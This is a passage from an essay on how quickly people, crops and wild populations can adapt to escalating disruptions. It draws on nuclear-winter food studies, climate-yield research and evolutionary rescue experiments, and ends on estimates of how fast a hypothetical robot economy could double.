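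Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017) are more hopeful. In *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled*, they argue that, with minimal preparation, everyone could still eat. People would extract food from the leaves of dying plants, grow mushrooms on leaves and dead trees, and give the residue to cattle and rabbits. They would also fish and plant hardy crops in the tropics.

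But Denkenberger and colleagues consider a period of ten years. People can use leaves and trees killed by the cold only once, so these would help much less if the darkness lasted. In the 2025 review, Denkenberger and his co-authors are also more doubtful about these foods. They warn that gathering dead leaves could cost too much, and that mushrooms turn plant matter into food less efficiently than other methods do.

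### What happens to trade

Countries that can't grow enough food would try to import it. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) compares how much food would still reach them in each scenario. The model starts from the trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans in 2022 and reduces each country's exports by the same percentage as its yield.

The loss-of-industry scenario uses yields from the later years of the crop study. The main dimmed-sunlight scenario is a war between India and Pakistan that produces 37 Tg of soot, a quarter of the amount in the standard nuclear winter case. It was chosen because it reduces wheat yields in a typical country by about as much as a loss of industry does.

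Food trade falls more when sunlight is reduced than when industry is lost. Most countries lose 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports in the 37 Tg war and 25 to 50 per cent after a loss of industry. Rice imports usually fall by 30 to 50 per cent in the war and by 20 to 30 per cent after a loss of industry. In the war, some countries, including Norway and Mongolia, lose up to 100 per cent of their wheat imports, and nearly every country in the Northern Hemisphere loses most or all of its maize imports. No country loses all its imports when only industry is lost.

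The difference comes from where the big exporters are. Cold does the most damage at high latitudes, so harvests collapse in Canada, Russia and much of the United States, leaving Australia as the only major wheat exporter. Losing fertiliser and fuel also hurts exporters more than most countries, because they farm intensively, but the damage is spread more evenly than it is with cold. Russia uses less fertiliser than its competitors and can keep exporting a good deal of wheat.

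When both catastrophes happen together, many countries lose 70 to 100 per cent of their imports. The combined loss is smaller than the sum of the two separate losses, because a lack of fertiliser does little further damage where crops have already frozen.

The comparison covers only the effect of smaller harvests. Jehn and colleagues leave out export bans, which would probably make both scenarios worse. They also leave out the loss of transport, although ships, trains and lorries would run short of fuel if industry failed. They accept that losing transport could make a loss of industry the worse of the two scenarios. The figure of 25 to 50 per cent is therefore better read as a minimum.

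### Settling at a lower level

If every crop lost 48 per cent, the worst average in the table, the world could still produce enough food for everyone. The 5,600 kcal per person per day that Rivers and colleagues count for 2020 would fall to about 2,900, or 2,600 if people wasted a tenth of it, which is above the minimum of 2,100. With a loss of 60 per cent and the same waste, about 2,000 would be left, slightly below the minimum. Because these are world averages, people would have to eat the crops that now go to animals and biofuel, and somebody would have to move food from places with a surplus to places without one. Cole and colleagues go much further, concluding that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over.

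If the new level is too low, people have time to close the gap because it does not grow while they work on it. Let G be the initial shortfall as a share of each year's need, and let a be the share of need that new production adds each year. The shortage lasts G/a years, and covering it takes G²/(2a) years' worth of stored food. If the shortfall is 30 per cent and new production adds 10 percentage points a year, the shortage lasts three years and uses up about five and a half months of food. Moersdorf and colleagues put the world's reserves at four to seven months. Once the gap has closed, people only have to maintain the new production.

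If the shortfall also grows by r each year, the same effort closes the gap after G/(a − r) years, provided a is larger than r. If r is 5 percentage points, the shortage lasts six years instead of three and uses up almost eleven months of food. If r is 10 points, the shortage never ends.

A fixed level also lets people learn from experience. García Martínez and colleagues suggest that governments prepare a "reverse roadmap" for returning temporarily to simpler farming, water and energy systems, and study Cuba, which had to farm with much less imported fuel and fertiliser after the Soviet Union collapsed. They add that no past case fits well, and Cuba could still trade with countries whose factories worked. But after a loss of industry, a farmer who chose the wrong crop rotation one year could correct it the next, and seed that grew well without fertiliser would do so again the following season,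 whereas if conditions kept changing, seed chosen for one decade might fail in the next.

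## Greenhouse warming: adapting farms to conditions that keep changing

Greenhouse warming is already changing the conditions for which farmers choose their seed. It is the only growing, worldwide disruption of farming for which researchers have measured how much adaptation helps. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for the world's governments. Its *Summary for Policymakers* reports that the world was 1.09°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in the late nineteenth century, and 0.19°C warmer than in 2003–2012. The midpoints of 2003–2012 and 2011–2020 are eight years apart, so the planet was warming by about 0.24°C a decade. This is close to steady escalation, D = r · t, with a small r.

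### How much of the loss farmers recover

Earlier studies of climate and harvests tended to assume that farmers would adapt either perfectly or not at all, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*. Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, tried to measure what farmers really do. They collected yields of maize, soybeans, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum from 12,658 regions in 54 countries, covering two-thirds of the world's crop calories.

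Farmers can respond to heat by switching varieties, planting earlier or changing how much fertiliser they use, but there is no worldwide record of who did what. Hultgren and colleagues therefore assumed that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation make similar choices. If a week of extreme heat cuts the harvest by 10 per cent in a mild region but by 5 per cent in a hot region that is otherwise similar, farmers in the hot region are presumably doing something that protects their crops, even if nobody knows what it is. As the mild region warms, its farmers should start doing the same.

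This method can underestimate adaptation because no region's harvest reflects seeds that nobody has bred yet. It can also overestimate adaptation, because farmers in hot regions have had generations to adjust, while those in newly hot regions may need a long time to catch up.

The study estimates that each degree of global warming would cut food production by 120 kcal per person per day. The researchers' summary describes this as 4.4 per cent of present production in one place and 4.4 per cent of recommended consumption in another. At three degrees the loss would be 360 kcal, which Solomon Hsiang, a senior author, compares to everyone giving up breakfast. Even then the world would grow more than twice what people need. Hsiang expects the harm to come through higher prices, which hurt people who already struggle to buy food.

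If emissions stay very high, the projections for world yields are as follows. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield loss that remains | 8% | 24% |
| Share of losses offset by adaptation and rising incomes | 23% | 34% |
| Yield loss without either | about 10% | about 36% |

Farmers offset a larger share of the damage in 2100 than in 2050, but the remaining loss is three times as large. With moderate emissions, adaptation and rising incomes offset only 6 per cent of losses in 2050 and 12 per cent in 2100. All these figures are relative to yields without further warming, so harvests could still be larger than today's.

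The averages combine crops with very different results. Adaptation removes 79 per cent of the projected damage to rice in 2100 but has no detectable effect on wheat. Rice also benefits from warmer nights, and its yields are about as likely to rise as to fall.

Under very high emissions, yields would fall most in the places that now produce the most food. They would fall by up to 41 per cent in rich breadbaskets such as the American Midwest, by 28 per cent in the poorest regions, where people depend on cassava, and by around 18 per cent in many other low- and middle-income regions. The same warming does more damage in mild climates because farmers there have had little reason to buy the protection against heat that farmers in hot places already have.

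### Two decades in American counties

Burke and Emerick (2016), in *Adaptation to Climate Change*, studied how farmers in the eastern United States coped with warming that had already happened. They had a natural experiment because some counties warmed by more than 1°C between 1980 and 2000 while others cooled slightly. In Iowa, for example, Lee County warmed by about half a degree while Mahaska County, 130 kilometres away, cooled by about 0.3°C (American Economic Association, *Can American agriculture adapt to a hotter climate?*, 2016).

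They first estimated what heat does before anyone can adjust to it. From one year to the next, every extra 24 hours above 29°C cut a county's maize yield by 0.56 per cent. They then compared the change in each county's average heat over the two decades with the change in its average yield. If farmers had adapted, those in the counties that warmed most should have lost less than the yearly figure predicts. The long-run loss was 0.44 per cent. The share of the harm that adaptation removed is therefore

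1 − 0.44/0.56 ≈ 21 per cent.

For soybeans the share was 32 per cent. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero, and Burke and Emerick conclude that adaptation offset less than half of the harm, and more likely none of it.

Revenue from all crops held up no better than yields, which suggests that farmers did not protect their incomes by switching crops. The researchers also checked whether people were leaving the hottest counties or giving up farmland there, but found no clear answer. At this rate of adaptation, maize yields in the region would be about 15 per cent lower by 2050 than without climate change. The drought and heatwave of 2012 did similar damage in a single summer.

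The data can't show why farmers adapted so little. They may have been slow to notice the change, in which case they would catch up as the trend became obvious. Or there may have been little they could do.

A third possibility is that the farmers had no lasting change to adapt to. Massetti (2015), in *Did farmers in the Eastern US adapt to climate change?*, questions whether the climate there had changed at all. Burke and Emerick compared average weather from 1978 to 1982 with that from 1998 to 2002, and five years is short enough for a run of hot summers to look like a trend. The differences between counties probably came from natural swings in ocean temperatures and air currents. A farmer who thought they were temporary would have been sensible not to buy an irrigation system.

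Other researchers have found more adaptation in the United States. Vilgalys (2023), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Measuring Climate Adaptation*, also compares the short-run and long-run effects of heat on American maize and soybeans, but uses a more flexible statistical method and finds that farmers offset a significant part of the harm in the long run. Moscona and Sastry studied seed companies and inventors instead of farmers. Since the middle of the twentieth century, new varieties and patents have shifted towards the crops most exposed to extreme heat, and they estimate that this has offset 20 per cent of potential losses in American agriculture. They add that innovation can also make things worse, because a farmer whose seed does very well in good weather but poorly in heat has more to lose.

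The evidence from America is therefore unsettled, but none of these studies suggests that adaptation has cancelled the harm.

### Seed bred for a cooler climate

Adaptation is difficult partly because new seed takes so long to reach farmers. Challinor, Koehler and colleagues (2016), in *Current warming will reduce yields unless maize breeding and seed systems adapt*, studied this delay in Africa. Breeders choose parent plants and cross them over many seasons. Governments then test the result, seed companies multiply it, and farmers decide whether to trust it. In the slowest case this takes 34 years, including 13 for selection and breeding. Farmers then commonly keep a variety for another 13 years.

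Warming during those years matters because maize ripens by accumulated heat. Each day adds the number of degrees by which its average temperature exceeds a base of about 8°C, and the plant matures once the total reaches a level set by its genes. A variety that needs 120 days at an average of 24°C gains 16 degree-days each day and ripens at 1,920. At 25°C it gains 17 a day and ripens after about 113 days, which leaves it a week less to use sunlight and rain to fill its grain.

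Challinor and colleagues considered a slow cycle in which breeders develop a variety between 2015 and 2027 and farmers grow it from 2049 to 2061. They calculated that, in lowland regions with high emissions, the trial fields would have to be 0.5°C warmer for the variety to suit the later climate, or 1°C warmer if the two climate models that project the least warming are wrong. Over 34 years, that is roughly 0.15 to 0.3°C a decade.

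The distance between the climate a crop suits and the climate it grows in is its adaptation lag. If the climate warms by r degrees a decade and L decades pass between breeding and use, then

lag = r · L.

With r at 0.3 and L at 3.4, the lag is about 1°C. It grows from about 0.8°C when farmers first plant the seed to 1.2°C by the time they replace it. If warming continues at the same pace, the next variety will be just as far behind. If breeders halved L, they would halve the lag.

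Challinor and colleagues estimate that the slowest cycle would reduce maize yields by 2.5 to 5 per cent across most of Africa under very high emissions. This counts only the effect of a shorter growing season. Heat can also damage the flowers, but the temperature at which this damage begins was too uncertain for the researchers to detect a clear trend. The estimate could be too high, because breeders who select plants in a steadily warming field may unintentionally favour slower-ripening ones. The researchers doubt that this would help much, since temperatures fluctuate from decade to decade.

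People can shorten a lag by working faster or by preparing for future conditions. The paper's fastest breeding programme starts from advanced plants, uses genetic markers and produces a new hybrid in six years instead of 13. Governments could also simplify their tests and accept each other's results. Breeders could prepare for a warmer climate by growing trial plants in hotter places, and had found sites for this in Zimbabwe, Kenya and Ethiopia.

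But breeding for a future climate requires a reasonable forecast. If breeders expect too much warming, they produce a variety that is still ripening when the rains stop. The researchers therefore used the smallest warming in their projections as the target, so breeders who follow it may still prepare for too little warming. African breeders have often selected for the opposite trait, early ripening, because it lets maize finish before a drought begins.

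Slowing the warming would also reduce the lag. The study finds that by 2100, moving from the highest emissions path to the lowest would help at least as much as moving from the slowest breeding cycle to the fastest.

### Soft and hard limits

Faster breeding helps only as long as some plant can cope with the conditions. *Climate change will reduce maize yields unless breeding and seed systems adapt*, an article by CCAFS, the research programme that helped to fund the maize study, points out that even the best variety is useless if the rains fail completely. Some farmers might have to grow something else or stop farming.

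The IPCC defines a limit to adaptation as the point at which people can no longer protect what matters to them from intolerable risks. The limit is soft if ways to adapt may exist but people can't currently use them, and hard if nothing they could do would work.

In the IPCC's example of a soft limit for crops, poverty and politics keep farmers from adopting varieties that tolerate the new climate. Smallholders in parts of Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America have already reached soft limits, which money, better government or better information could ease. The IPCC's example of a hard limit comes after 2°C of global warming, when switching varieties can no longer offset the world's production losses.

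Even that hard limit applies to only one kind of adaptation. Farmers could still irrigate, plant different species or move, and consumers could eat crops that now go to animals. If the limit were reached, harvests would be lower than they would otherwise have been, but far from zero.

It is also hard to predict which kind of limit people will meet. PreventionWeb's *8 key messages about climate risks to agrifood systems* lists water shortage as a cause of hard limits in farming, but the IPCC's table classes the lack of irrigation water in Europe above 3°C of warming as a soft limit. Desalination could in principle supply the water, so whether the limit is soft or hard depends on what people can afford.

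Crop biology limits how far money alone can help farms adapt. According to *Plant Genetic Engineering*, a 2026 review, temperatures above 38°C shortly before flowering can sterilise rice pollen and cut the number of seeds by more than half. Irrigation or an earlier planting date might help rice avoid such heat.

Breeders may still have considerable room before they reach such limits. *Improving wheat tolerance to post-flowering heat using matched development stages*, also from 2026, compared 25 types of wheat by how many days above 32°C they could endure after flowering before yield or grain quality fell below a useful level. The hardiest lasted more than twice as long as the weakest, and some did much better than modern Australian varieties. If breeders can combine that tolerance with high yields, wheat could do much better than the crops now grown. However, the types that tolerated heat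 best tended to yield less in good conditions, so farmers may have to accept smaller harvests in every cool year in exchange for the protection.

### Why harvests have risen anyway

According to the IPCC, agriculture has become more productive even as the planet warmed, but climate change has slowed that growth over the past fifty years. The slowdown was mainly in middle and low latitudes, while some colder regions benefited.

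This is good evidence that a slow disruption need not reduce the food supply. Farmers don't have to cancel every effect of warming if other improvements outweigh the losses it causes. Suppose that better seed, fertiliser and machinery raise yields by 1.5 per cent a year and warming lowers them by 0.3 per cent. Yields still grow by 1.2 per cent a year, and the harvests show no sign of a crisis.

The same example shows why rising yields are weak evidence of adaptation to heat. If the improvements would have come anyway, farmers may have harvested more each year without doing anything about the warming. To measure adaptation, researchers have to estimate how much damage heat still does to crops, as Burke and Emerick did.

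This argument also depends on yields continuing to grow. If improvements added only 0.2 per cent a year to yields while warming kept reducing them by 0.3 per cent, yields would begin to fall even if the climate trend did not change. Much of the improvement depends on fertiliser, fuel and other things farmers buy, so a loss of industry would remove many of the gains that have hidden the effects of heat.

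Some research supports expecting more from adaptation than farmers have achieved so far. Minoli, Jägermeyr and colleagues (2022), in *Global crop yields can be lifted by timely adaptation of growing periods*, argue that farmers could raise yields by adjusting when crops grow as the climate changes. These gains depend on adjusting in time, and a farmer may wait decades for suitable seed, whereas a model can change a crop's growing period as soon as the climate makes it necessary.

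### What changes when disruption doubles

Delays, partial protection and hard limits would affect farming under any escalating disruption, but their consequences depend heavily on how the disruption grows. Suppose adaptation removes a third of the damage, about what Hultgren and colleagues project for 2100. If damage grows steadily and would become unbearable after 60 years without adaptation, adaptation postpones that point by 30 years, which is enough time to breed new crops or deal with the cause. If damage doubled every year, the same adaptation would postpone that point by about seven months.

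The breeding lag changes even more. Under steady warming it stays the same from one variety to the next, but a disruption that doubled every year would be 64 times as large after six years, the time the fastest breeding takes. Those six years don't include testing, seed production and persuading farmers. In an emergency, people could skip some of these steps, which take up most of the slow cycle, but plants would still need time to grow and set seed.

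Hard limits depend on how bad conditions are, so they carry over more directly. Rice pollen would fail at the same temperature whether the heat took a century or a month to arrive. But faster change would give people less warning. When warming is a few tenths of a degree a decade, farmers can watch their yields decline for many seasons before a crop becomes hopeless. If the severity of conditions doubled every year, it would go from half the fatal level to the fatal level in one year.

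The percentages don't apply to a hypothetical AI economy. Farmers achieved them in working economies, and where a region warms slowly, they can copy methods used in places that are already hot. If an AI economy pushed conditions beyond those of any place where people now farm, farmers could not copy methods from elsewhere.

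## When adaptation can keep up: evidence from evolving populations

An adaptation lag need not be fatal, since seed adapted to a climate that is always one degree off from the current one still produces a harvest. Evolutionary biologists have worked out how fast conditions can change before the lag becomes fatal for plants, animals and microbes that adapt by natural selection. Their theory is easier to test than one about human societies, because researchers can set up hundreds of populations in a laboratory or a computer and see which ones die out.

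### Chasing a moving target

Great tits do best if their chicks hatch when caterpillars are most plentiful. As springs get warmer, the caterpillars appear earlier, and the best date for laying eggs becomes earlier too. Birds that lay early then raise more young than those that lay late. If each bird simply inherits its laying date, the next generation lays a little earlier on average, so the population's laying dates shift with the caterpillars.

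In 1993, Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published a theory of how populations adapt when the best value of a trait keeps moving, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch developed it further in 1995. Bürger and Krall (2004) set out the mathematics in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*. In a simplified form, the best value moves by a fixed amount k every generation, and the lag, x, is the distance between it and the population's average.

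A lag slows the population's growth:

growth rate = rₘₐₓ − (γ/2) · x²

Here rₘₐₓ is the growth rate of a perfectly adapted population, and γ (gamma) is the strength of selection, or how steeply survival falls as birds' timing moves away from the best date. Because x is squared, falling twice as far behind reduces the growth rate by four times as much.

A lag also makes the population evolve faster:

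change in the average trait per generation = V · γ · x

V, the genetic variance, measures how much individuals differ because of genes they can pass on. If all the birds had the same genes, V would be zero and the average would never change.

At first the lag is small, so the population hardly evolves and the best date pulls ahead. The lag widens until the population evolves by exactly k per generation. From then on V · γ · x = k, and the lag stays at

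x = k/(V · γ).

The population survives if its growth rate at that lag is not negative. It can just replace itself when

rₘₐₓ = (γ/2) · (k/(V · γ))² = k²/(2 · γ · V²),

and solving for k gives the critical rate of change, the fastest steady change that the population can survive indefinitely:

kₘₐₓ = V · √(2 · γ · rₘₐₓ).

In an invented example, a perfectly adapted population doubles every generation, so rₘₐₓ is about 0.69. With the trait measured in days, V is 6 and γ is 0.005, which makes the critical rate about half a day per generation. If the best date moves by 0.3 days a generation, the birds settle ten days behind it and their population still grows. If it moves by half a day, they settle almost 17 days behind and only just replace themselves.

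Doubling the genetic variance doubles the critical rate, whereas doubling rₘₐₓ raises it by only about 40 per cent. Stronger selection also raises it, up to a point, because it keeps the population close to the best value. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) explain in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* that under weak selection a population can fall far behind before it evolves fast enough to keep pace, and by then it may be shrinking.

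A population can look healthy for a long time even when conditions are changing faster than its critical rate. If the best date moved by one day per generation, twice the critical rate in the example, the birds would take about 23 generations to fall 17 days behind. Until then their numbers could still grow, and an observer would see laying dates moving steadily in the right direction. Once numbers fall, the population loses genetic variation, which slows its evolution further, so extinction usually follows quickly. *Adaptation to a changing environment* (2022) describes some versions of the theory in which the population collapses abruptly when conditions change too fast.

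### How fast real populations can change

Field data give some support to the idea of a constant lag. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, a 2019 study of seasonal timing in wild animals, found that selection on timing persisted but did not get stronger over the years. The theory predicts this pattern for animals that stay a fixed distance behind the best timing, but the pattern does not show that the distance is safe. Kopp and Matuszewski report that in a Dutch population of great tits, even mild warming would move the best laying date at close to the maximum rate the birds could sustain.

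To compare traits, biologists measure change in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals differ. Using realistic values in the formula, Kopp and Matuszewski conclude that, as a rule of thumb, most populations can sustain a change of at most about 0.1 standard deviations per generation. In large populations, genetic variance can rise up to fourfold as rare genes spread once the target starts moving, but this may take too long if the change is fast.

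*Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) gives a newer, lower estimate. The researchers simulated almost 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species. The best trait value moved at a different speed for each population. Only 5.1 per cent of the populations survived all 240,000 generations, and half were extinct within 141. From the survivors, the researchers estimate that a typical species can sustain a change of 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, or less.

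Even 141 generations is probably an overestimate. The simulation restored every population to full size each generation if any members survived. When Pagel and colleagues instead counted a population as lost once half of it died in a single generation, the median survival time fell to 47 generations.

Faster change is possible for a while, but many individuals die. During one drought, the average beak size of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations while 85 per cent of the birds died. Fruit-fly breeders have changed the number of bristles on the abdomen by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations. Artificial selection of this kind typically removes 80 to 95 per cent of each generation, and the breeders then bring the numbers back up, whereas a wild population has to recover without that help.

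At 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, a species needs about 33 generations to shift a trait by one standard deviation. For humans that would take 800 to 1,000 years. People have to adapt to faster changes through what they learn and build, so the theory is useful here for explaining how a lag develops, but not for its estimates of how fast populations adapt.

The theory also makes a large number of survivors less reassuring. A large population is much less likely than a small one to die out by bad luck or from an accumulation of harmful mutations. But Bürger and Krall find that if the best trait value moves by 10 per cent of a standard deviation or more per generation, even a large population is not guaranteed to last long. Every member faces the same change, so having more members does not slow it down.

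### Bacteria and a rising antibiotic

When conditions change in a single jump, the best trait value moves once and stays there. The population can shrink for a time and still recover if it evolves towards the new value before its numbers get too low. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue, and it is most likely when the jump is not too big and the population is large. Under steady change, a population that has begun to shrink cannot recover this way, because the best trait value keeps moving away from it.

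In *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change* (Nature, 2013), Haley Lindsey, Jenna Gallie, Susan Taylor and Benjamin Kerr tested whether the speed at which a population reaches harsh conditions affects its survival. They exposed 1,255 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to rifampicin, an antibiotic. Such populations contain around ten billion cells, which divide within minutes or hours, so researchers can watch them evolve.

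Every few generations, the researchers moved part of each population into fresh liquid. Macmillan's *Apply What You’ve Learned*, a textbook exercise based on the paper, describes the three treatments:

| Treatment | When the antibiotic reached its highest dose |
|---|---|
| Sudden | Immediately after the first transfer |
| Moderate | Halfway through the series of transfers |
| Gradual | At the very end of the series |

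The highest dose was the same in all three. The faster the researchers raised it, the fewer populations survived.

One explanation is that more bacteria stay alive when the dose rises slowly, so there are more chances for a helpful mutation to appear. The researchers found a second explanation in the survivors' mutations. Jenna Gallie writes that survivors of the slower treatments had a wider variety of mutations in *rpoB*, a gene for part of the machinery that copies DNA into RNA. Many of these survivors carried several mutations. The team used genetic engineering to test each one separately, according to the University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013). Some protected the bacteria only at low doses, but bacteria with one of these could gain another mutation, and the two together protected them at the highest dose.

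Populations exposed to the full dose at once could not take this two-step route, because the first mutation did not help them. They survived only if they happened to have a single mutation that was strong enough by itself. In the researchers' words, "rapid environmental change closes off paths that are accessible under gradual change". A theoretical study, *Effective decoupling of mutations and the resulting loss of biodiversity* (2025), similarly predicts that populations in a faster-changing environment will repeatedly need mutations with larger effects.

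The gradual populations also spent the least time at the highest dose, which may explain part of the difference in survival. Exposure time does not explain why useful first-step mutations were missing after a sudden increase, so the finding about mutations is stronger than the finding about survival. The dose stopped rising in all three treatments, so the experiment compares routes to a lasting shift in dose and does not show how long bacteria could keep up with a dose that continued to rise.

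Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, a 2025 review, explains why evolutionary rescue is hard to demonstrate in nature. Extinction depends partly on chance, so researchers need many similar populations, which they must follow for many generations. If a declining population recovers, it may have evolved, or its surroundings may have improved.

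Human techniques can also build on one another. A farmer who has learned to grow legumes during a mild fertiliser shortage is better prepared for a severe one. If the severe shortage came first, that farmer would have to learn everything at once and might have no harvest to live on in the meantime.

### An equation for the gap

In the evolutionary theory, a population adapts faster the further behind it is. The same may be roughly true of people, who build more greenhouses when food is shorter. Let E be the distance that conditions have moved from the old normal, and let A be the distance to which people have adapted, both measured on the same scale. The simplest version of the rule is then

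dA/dt = (E − A)/T

The left side is the speed at which people adapt, and E − A is the gap still to close. T now stands for the response time, not the doubling time. If conditions stopped changing, the gap would shrink to about 37 per cent of its size after T years and to about 14 per cent after 2T years. For the imaginary birds, T is 1/(V · γ), or about 33 generations.

All the numbers below are illustrations, and T is two years unless stated otherwise.

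In a lasting shift, E stays at its new level and the gap closes. In a fading shock, the gap closes sooner because conditions improve while people adapt. If the disruption fades as quickly as the soot in the nuclear winter simulation (τ = 3.5 years), the gap closes after about 2.6 years. For a while after that, people are prepared for worse conditions than they face, like farmers who still plant cold-weather maize after the summers have begun to warm.

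If conditions worsen steadily, so that E = k · t, the gap grows at first and then settles at

gap = k · T.

The same rule applies to maize seed, which lags behind a warming climate. Cutting the response time from two years to six months would permanently reduce the gap to a quarter of its size.

Now suppose that conditions grow exponentially at rate g, so that E is proportional to e^(gt). After a while A grows at the same rate and remains a fixed share of E. Call that share a. Substituting A = a · E into the equation gives g · a = (1 − a)/T, so a = 1/(1 + gT), and the gap is the rest:

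gap = E · gT/(1 + gT).

This gap is a constant share of a quantity that keeps doubling, so the gap doubles too. A faster response reduces that share, but the gap still eventually reaches any given size. If conditions double every year, g is about 0.69, which gives the following results.

| Response time | Gap as a share of E | Delay before the gap reaches a given size, compared with a two-year response |
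|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 58% | — |
| 1 year | 41% | 0.5 years |
| 6 months | 26% | 1.2 years |
| 1 month | 5% | 3.4 years |
| 1 week | 1.3% | 5.5 years |

Cutting the response time from two years to six months therefore delays any given gap by only about 1.2 doublings, or 14 months here. A society that could adapt in a week would gain five and a half years.

The same improvement gains far more time when growth is slow. If conditions doubled every twenty years, cutting the response time from two years to six months would delay a given gap by about 39 years. The time people could gain in a hypothetical AI economy would therefore depend heavily on how fast its industry doubled.

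A more detailed model of evolution leads to a similar conclusion. In *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments*, Roques, Patout and colleagues (2020) studied asexual organisms, such as many microbes, whose best trait value moves away in proportion to t^α, where t is time. If α is less than 1, the movement keeps slowing and the population eventually catches up. If α equals 1, the speed is constant and the population survives if that speed is below a critical value. If α is greater than 1, the movement keeps accelerating and the loss of fitness grows without limit, so Roques and colleagues conclude that adaptation is not possible. The last case also covers repeated doubling, which eventually outpaces any power of t. However, these are long-run results, and a population could still survive if the doubling stopped early enough.

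### What foresight changes

Unlike natural selection, which can favour only what works now, people can prepare for future conditions. This is a serious objection to comparing people with birds or bacteria, and the gap equation shows how much it matters. If people build for the conditions they expect in F years rather than today's, the gap under steady change becomes k · (T − F), so looking ahead by exactly the response time (F = T) closes it.

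Foresight can also close the gap when conditions double every year. To make up exactly for a response time of two years, people would have to aim at the conditions expected in about 15 months, which would be 2.4 times as severe as today's. So a slow response does not by itself prevent people from keeping up with exponential growth.

Foresight is less reliable than this calculation suggests, because forecasts can be wrong. If people always prepared for conditions 10 per cent milder than the ones that came, the gap would always be 10 per cent of E, so it would double every year. They would have gained about two and a half years compared with having no foresight. Under steady change, a mistake about the speed also leaves a gap, but the gap stays the same size.

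Some animals can adjust to their environment without genetic change, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. Great tits, for example, lay earlier in warm springs, because spring temperature helps to predict when caterpillars will appear. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) added plasticity to the moving-target model. If plasticity makes half of the necessary adjustment, evolution has to make only the other half, and the critical rate doubles. But Chevin and colleagues note that plasticity may reduce fitness, which lowers rₘₐₓ and with it the critical rate. Plasticity can also do harm when the signal is misleading, since a bird that responds strongly to a false spring will lay at the wrong time.

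Planning has similar costs for people, who must pay for forecasts, stocks and spare factories before they need them, but its benefits can be large. The fruit-fly breeders achieved five to ten times the rate of change that Pagel and colleagues think wild populations can sustain. Yet if conditions changed twice as fast each year, a critical rate ten times as high would give a population only another 3.3 years before it could no longer keep up.

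Trade gives people another advantage over wild animals. Animals can sometimes escape a change by moving to a place that still suits them, while people can stay where they are and import food. This works well as long as some regions have a surplus. It helps less if conditions worsen everywhere, because exporting countries then have less to spare.

In another respect, the gap equation is too optimistic about people, because it puts no limit on how fast they can adapt. To keep even a constant share of their protection while conditions doubled every year, they would have to build twice as much of it each year as the year before. The seaweed plan for nuclear winter requires a single 300-fold expansion of rope-making, whereas annual doubling would require another 300-fold expansion roughly every eight years. Evolving populations also have a maximum rate of adaptation. *Failure of the fittest* (2026),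 a study of organisms that reproduce without sex, finds that once they can't keep pace, the damage from their lag keeps growing while their rate of adaptation stays the same.

The response time could also get longer as conditions worsened. A shrinking population of birds loses genetic variation and evolves more slowly. Similarly, hungry countries might have fewer engineers to spare and less reliable supplies of steel and electricity. But people could also shorten their response time through practice, or with machines of their own. To stop the gap from growing, they would have to halve their response time every time conditions doubled. After ten doublings, a response time that started at two years would have to be about 17 hours.

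The equation also assumes that some form of adaptation exists for every level of E. But each method has a hard limit, such as the temperature at which rice pollen dies, and there may be conditions that no method can cope with. Suppose no method works beyond 100 times the present disruption. If the disruption grows each year by its present size, it reaches that limit after 99 years. If it doubles every year, it reaches the limit in less than seven, even if people forecast it perfectly and never fall behind.

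## An AI economy that keeps doubling: growth rates and waste heat

When a disruption keeps doubling, the time people have to respond depends mainly on how long each doubling takes. The world's energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year in the industrial era, doubling roughly every 35 years. Some researchers think a hypothetical economy run entirely by AI and robots could double in about a year. All energy use ends as heat, so if that economy's energy use also doubled every year, its waste heat would go from negligible to dangerous in about a decade.

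### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. They call the paper a rough research note. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation, and Hadshar also collected the forecasting tournament's arguments about AI.

Today, factories need workers, so the number of people limits how fast production can grow. If robots could do every job in mines, steelworks and robot factories, each new batch of robots would add to the workforce that builds the next batch. The factories would grow as a network, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

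Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, for example by watching them through their phones and giving advice. They think better workers, better-run firms and office staff switching to manual work could together raise physical output about tenfold, but only once. Growth could continue only after robots replaced the workers, and it might speed up further if very small machines could eventually build things atom by atom.

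One estimate of how long the first robots would take to double is based on comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. Each year, American manufacturing adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If it made only more factories, it would need about two years to duplicate itself. Running day and night under AI management might reduce that to a year or less.

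They also ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. Suppose a $100,000 robot replaces a labourer who earns $40,000 a year. If it works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done in each, its work is worth $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. But its price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, they would have to build a second factory within that year, and the factory's share of each robot's cost would be ten times as large. After allowing for this, and for cheaper planning and design by AI, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year.

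The paper is not entirely consistent about the first doubling time, which is "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. It cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, since each has doubled in about two years. However, a single growing industry can draw steel and workers from all the others, which is impossible when the whole economy doubles.

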